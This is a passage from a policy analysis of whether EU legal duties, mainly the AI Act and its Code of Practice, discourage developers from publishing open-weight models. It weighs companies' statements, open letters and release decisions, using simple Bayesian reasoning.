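| Tencent | China | Medium and growing: sells Hy3 in Europe | Published (Hy3) | Exclusion removed in July 2026, still in some older licences |
| Moonshot | China | Low | Published (Kimi K3) | Apparently the same as elsewhere |
| DeepSeek | China | Low | Published | Same as elsewhere |

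If legal duties strongly deterred open release, the companies at the top of the table would be more reluctant to publish their models than those at the bottom. Mistral is the most exposed and published its strongest model anyway. Alibaba is the only one of the five to hold back its largest models, but it withholds them from Americans and Chinese too. Tencent is about as exposed as Alibaba and made the opposite choice.

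Five companies are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and they differ in more than their exposure to legal duties. Mistral markets itself on independence from foreign suppliers, so closing its models would hurt its business more than it would hurt Alibaba's. It might have published Large 4 even if legal duties discouraged release, because its business depends on open weights.

Legal exposure seems to affect compliance. Mistral signed the Code and has published a training-data summary, while most of the Chinese developers had done neither when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The prospect of penalties may have influenced what these companies disclose about their models more than whether they publish the weights.

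## What developers say about regulation and openness

Release records can't show what a developer would have done without the law. The developer's managers and lawyers know most about that, so their statements are worth examining. Companies and open-source organisations have explained particular releases and made general claims about how regulation affects openness. They made most of the general claims while officials were still writing or reconsidering the rules, when a company that wanted lighter rules could gain by predicting that heavy ones would drive models away.

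### How much a statement can show

A complaint is evidence that a law deters a company only if a deterred company would be more likely to make it than an undeterred one. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds afterwards = odds before × P(complaint if deterred) / P(complaint if not deterred)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a law deters a company. A deterred company would complain 90 per cent of the time, and an undeterred company that wants lighter rules would complain 80 per cent of the time, so a complaint raises the observer's estimate only to 22 per cent. If the company also cancels a profitable launch, which a deterred company might do 50 per cent of the time and an undeterred one 5 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 74 per cent.

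If a company cancels a launch over privacy law, that is evidence about the effect of privacy law, not the AI Act. Public statements often use "regulation" to cover data protection, copyright and the AI Act together, so it matters which law a speaker names. It also matters whether the speaker is predicting a change or reporting one, and what the speaker does afterwards.

### The 2024 letter on data rules

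On 19 September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Meta, Spotify and others had criticised the EU's decisions on data privacy and AI in an open letter. The letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, has 49 signatories, including Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun of Meta, Daniel Ek of Spotify, and the heads of Ericsson, SAP and thyssenkrupp. They warn that Europe will miss out on open models and multimodal models. Two months earlier, Meta had said it would withhold such models from the EU.

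The letter's signatories name the GDPR and complain that data protection authorities have created "huge uncertainty" about which data developers may use for training. They want quick, consistent decisions that let developers train on Europeans' data. They never mention the AI Act, which had entered into force the month before. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, concluded that the letter was not meant to challenge the Act.

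The letter doesn't say which decisions were inconsistent. In GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested that they concerned the collection of data from public web pages. The GDPR doesn't make clear whether developers may do this, so authorities in countries such as the Netherlands and France had reached slightly different conclusions. Meta had also stopped training on EU data at the request of Ireland's regulator. GZERO Media called the letter "a pressure campaign with few specifics".

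The signatories predict that Europeans won't have access to some technologies and that the next open models won't reflect European languages and culture. The second prediction is about the quality of models, not whether developers release them.

Most of the signatories also have no frontier model to release. An executive at Prada or SAP can describe what a company would lose without open models, but doesn't know why Meta withholds one. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, told GZERO Media that Meta was the only big name in AI to sign. The letter's evidence on why developers withhold their strongest weights therefore comes mostly from one company, and that evidence concerns privacy law.

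### Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice

At a company event in Brussels in February 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the AI Act's draft Code of Practice "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). He also said it created unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models.

Kaplan announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the final version of the Code, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said this was because the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He didn't identify the uncertainties or the measures in the passage TipRanks quotes. He cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens and Airbus,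 had asked the Commission to pause the rules. He predicted that the overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

Kaplan no longer mentions open models in that passage. His objection applies equally to closed models, so it is a reason to expect fewer models in Europe, but not a move from open weights to closed.

Several of Meta's competitors signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it was still concerned that the AI Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. OpenAI considered it a workable way to comply with the Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. All three mainly sell access to closed models,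 so their signatures are little evidence about open release.

MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that the German developer had signed and that Mistral had said it would. Özcan and colleagues still considered it uncertain how open-weight developers worldwide would respond. xAI, which publishes the weights of older models, signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers the systemic-risk duties, which are the most likely to trouble a developer of open weights.

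Mistral signed even though it disliked parts of the law. The Decoder reports that it had joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, which the Commission refused to do. In a later policy playbook, Mistral says legal uncertainty has complicated its contracts and customer relationships. It wants the EU to resolve overlaps between seven laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act, define the systemic-risk thresholds, and wait to apply new rules until their guidelines exist.

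Mistral is reporting its own experience, which is better evidence than a prediction. But the playbook also asks for public contracts and tax credits for European AI companies, so Mistral has an interest in describing Europe as a hard place to do business. The problems it describes involve customers and paperwork, not publishing weights.

### The organisations that sought an exemption

Open-source organisations had warned of a deterrent effect while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The software platform GitHub, which had lobbied for open-source developers since 2021, said in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) that the Act "risks chilling" open-source AI development.

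GitHub was introducing a joint paper with Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Open Future and two groups that build open models and datasets, EleutherAI and LAION. The paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, is much more specific than Meta's statements. It takes the European Parliament's draft duties for "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, and explains which ones a volunteer project could not meet:

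- A quality management system needs a finished product to aim at and staff who know the law.
- Independent auditors cost money, and outsiders can already inspect an open model.
- Only the owner of a computing cluster can measure its energy use accurately, and volunteer projects usually borrow their clusters.
- Somebody has to keep the documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had no legal existence for almost its first three years.

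These organisations also had an interest in lighter rules, but readers can check most of these points for themselves. The points concern whether a project is able to comply, not whether it would choose to. They apply best to volunteers and hardly at all to Meta.

The coalition called detailed documentation necessary for any successful open-source project. It proposed that every foundation model meet basic duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment, with heavier duties only for models that developers sold commercially or that passed some threshold. The final Act has similar tiers but waives technical documentation for open models. Because the coalition already thought open projects should provide that documentation, the waiver is less likely to have persuaded these groups to publish anything. The exemption from appointing an EU representative could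 matter more to a volunteer group outside Europe.

The Code of Practice led to a similar dispute. Early drafts required developers to have an acceptable use policy and to prohibit certain uses of their models. The Open Source Initiative explained in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* that an open-source licence can't forbid particular uses, so a developer would have had to choose between following the Code and being open source. It warned that this could "delay or even halt" open-source AI in Europe, because companies might avoid models they weren't sure were legal.

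The contradiction was real, and OpenForum Europe, which also works on open-source policy, found it too. But it concerned licences, so a developer could have followed the draft Code and still published its weights under a licence that forbade some uses, as Meta did with Llama. The third draft, in March 2025, made acceptable use policies optional. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on that draft, says the drafters also dealt with the company's complaint about redundant paperwork for open models without systemic risk.

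Jordan Maris, a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative who used to advise a member of the European Parliament, wrote on the organisation's forum that he was responsible for creating the exemption. In its slides for SFSCON (2024), a free-software conference, the organisation nevertheless calls the exemption imprecise and accuses companies of exploiting it for "openwashing", or passing off restricted models as open source. Maris had little to gain from criticising his own work, so the criticism deserves some weight. It suggests that the exemption changed what companies called their models, but not necessarily that it led them to publish weights.

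### The 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies in July 2026, asks American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It had 25 signatories at launch, according to Nvidia's copy, and more than 270 by 3 August. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, prompted the letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent the US government from imposing limits.

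The letter's signatories don't name any law, American or European. Mills (2026) nevertheless includes the letter in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, an article on industry's objections to the EU's evaluation rules. That is misleading, because the signatories oppose a ban on open weights, and the AI Act doesn't ban them. They also concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and they support evaluation and red-teaming, although they want protections to respond to demonstrated harms. Someone could sign the letter and still accept most of the Act's systemic-risk duties.

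Google and OpenAI were not among the first signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that these two companies and Anthropic, as leading developers of closed models, would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed within days, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Both companies signed against their apparent commercial interest, but signing does not commit them to publishing anything.

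Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but argued that those with such capabilities may carry more risk than closed models because the developer loses control of them. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it could take years. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

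This is close to the design of the AI Act's top tier, and it could likewise rule out open release for a model that is safe only with monitoring. Anthropic would benefit, since it publishes no Claude weights and competes with companies that give models away. But Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, a step he says would protect companies like his from competition.

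Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, was less careful. He said in October that open models carry more risk "by definition", as Constantin reported in *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition* (2026). He was speaking at an Irish government summit in Dublin eight days after Mistral launched Large 4. Constantin notes Anthropic's commercial interest but also cites evidence for the concern. The research group SaferAI found that the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's tasks on offensive hacking or dual-use biology. That finding supports a claim about risk, but it doesn't show that any developer has kept weights private because of the law.

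### What the speakers did next

| Statement | Law or rule at issue | Prediction or report | What the speakers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI and others, 2023 | Draft AI Act | Prediction of barriers to open development | No test, because legislators changed the draft |
| *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, 2024 | GDPR | Prediction that Europeans will lack open and multimodal models | Meta denied Europeans the rights to its multimodal Llama models |
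| Open Source Initiative, 2025 | Drafts of the Code | Prediction of delays to open-source AI | No test, because the drafters changed the text |
| Kaplan, July 2025 | Code and AI Act | Prediction of fewer or slower frontier models in Europe | Meta did not sign, but later launched Muse Spark in the EU and published Muse Spark Open |
| Google, 2025 | AI Act and Code | Warning of slower development and deployment | Signed the Code |
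| Mistral AI's playbook | Seven EU laws, including the AI Act | Report of legal uncertainty and overlapping rules | Signed the Code and published Large 4's weights |
| Microsoft and others, July 2026 | Possible American restrictions | Prediction of less competition and of innovation moving abroad | Meta and Mistral published large open models, while OpenAI and Google still depend on closed ones |
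| Anthropic, July 2026 | Proposed safety tests | Claim about risk, with no prediction about releases | Had already signed the Code, and keeps Claude closed |

Meta's exclusion of Europeans from its multimodal models is the only action in the table that both matches a prediction of withdrawal and required a sacrifice from the developer. Meta gave up European developers who might have built on those models. That loss makes its complaint about privacy law more credible, although Meta may also have accepted it to put pressure on regulators.

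Refusing to sign the Code could also mean larger fines for Meta, because the Commission takes such commitments into account when it sets them. The refusal is good evidence that Meta disliked the Code, but not that it would withhold models, and its releases in 2026 contradicted Kaplan's prediction. Kaplan could answer that Meta would have released more, or sooner, under lighter rules, or that the effect will take longer to appear. Either could be true, but he made neither argument in 2025.

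### No survey of release decisions

Nobody appears to have published a survey of developers about how the AI Act affects their decisions to release weights. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues likewise note that little is known about how the Hugging Face community is responding to the Act.

Two surveys are indirectly related to this subject. Mills describes a February 2026 survey, commissioned by the trade association ACT, which estimated that technology start-ups in the EU and UK lose an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year because regulation delays AI launches. Mills does not give the sample or the questions, and a delayed product launch need not involve any weights. Techzine's *‘Regulations are no fun, but uncertainty is even less so’* cites a Linux Foundation survey which found that most open-source developers were unsure how new legislation affected them. The article is mainly about the Cyber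 Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

A useful survey would ask developers about one actual decision instead of their opinions on regulation. It could ask which release options they considered for their latest model, which they chose, and whether a lawyer's advice changed the choice. It would list the GDPR, copyright law and the AI Act separately. It would have to include developers that published nothing, since those are the ones a deterrent would affect. Anonymity would reduce the incentive to exaggerate but not remove it, because respondents would know that lobbyists might quote the results.

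### Reasons that stay private

Someone who believes that legal duties deter open release could object that this method depends on evidence companies rarely produce. A lawyer could advise against publishing a model's weights, and the managers could agree, without anyone outside the meeting hearing about it. The company would also have good reason to keep quiet, because saying that it couldn't meet the duty to mitigate risks in an open release would mean admitting that its model might be dangerous.

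The objection applies to many developers, but its importance depends on how likely a developer is to speak up when the law deters it. A company that never discusses legal advice might stay silent 95 per cent of the time when deterred and 98 per cent when not. By Bayes' rule, its silence lowers the same 20 per cent starting estimate only to about 19 per cent. A company that campaigns against the law might stay silent 40 per cent of the time when deterred and 95 per cent when not, so its silence lowers the estimate to just under 10 per cent. Meta's silence about the Act is therefore more informative than a small start-up's.

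The effect of exemptions is also hard to observe because companies discuss these decisions in private. When a lawyer tells a start-up that an open licence would save it some paperwork, the public is no more likely to learn of it than when a lawyer advises against a release. Even people who attended the meeting may not know which reason decided the matter if cost, competition and fear of misuse all favoured the same choice.

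The AI Office may eventually learn more than outside researchers can. Developers can be fined for giving misleading answers to its formal requests for information, so those answers should be more reliable than open letters. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets and may never publish the answers.
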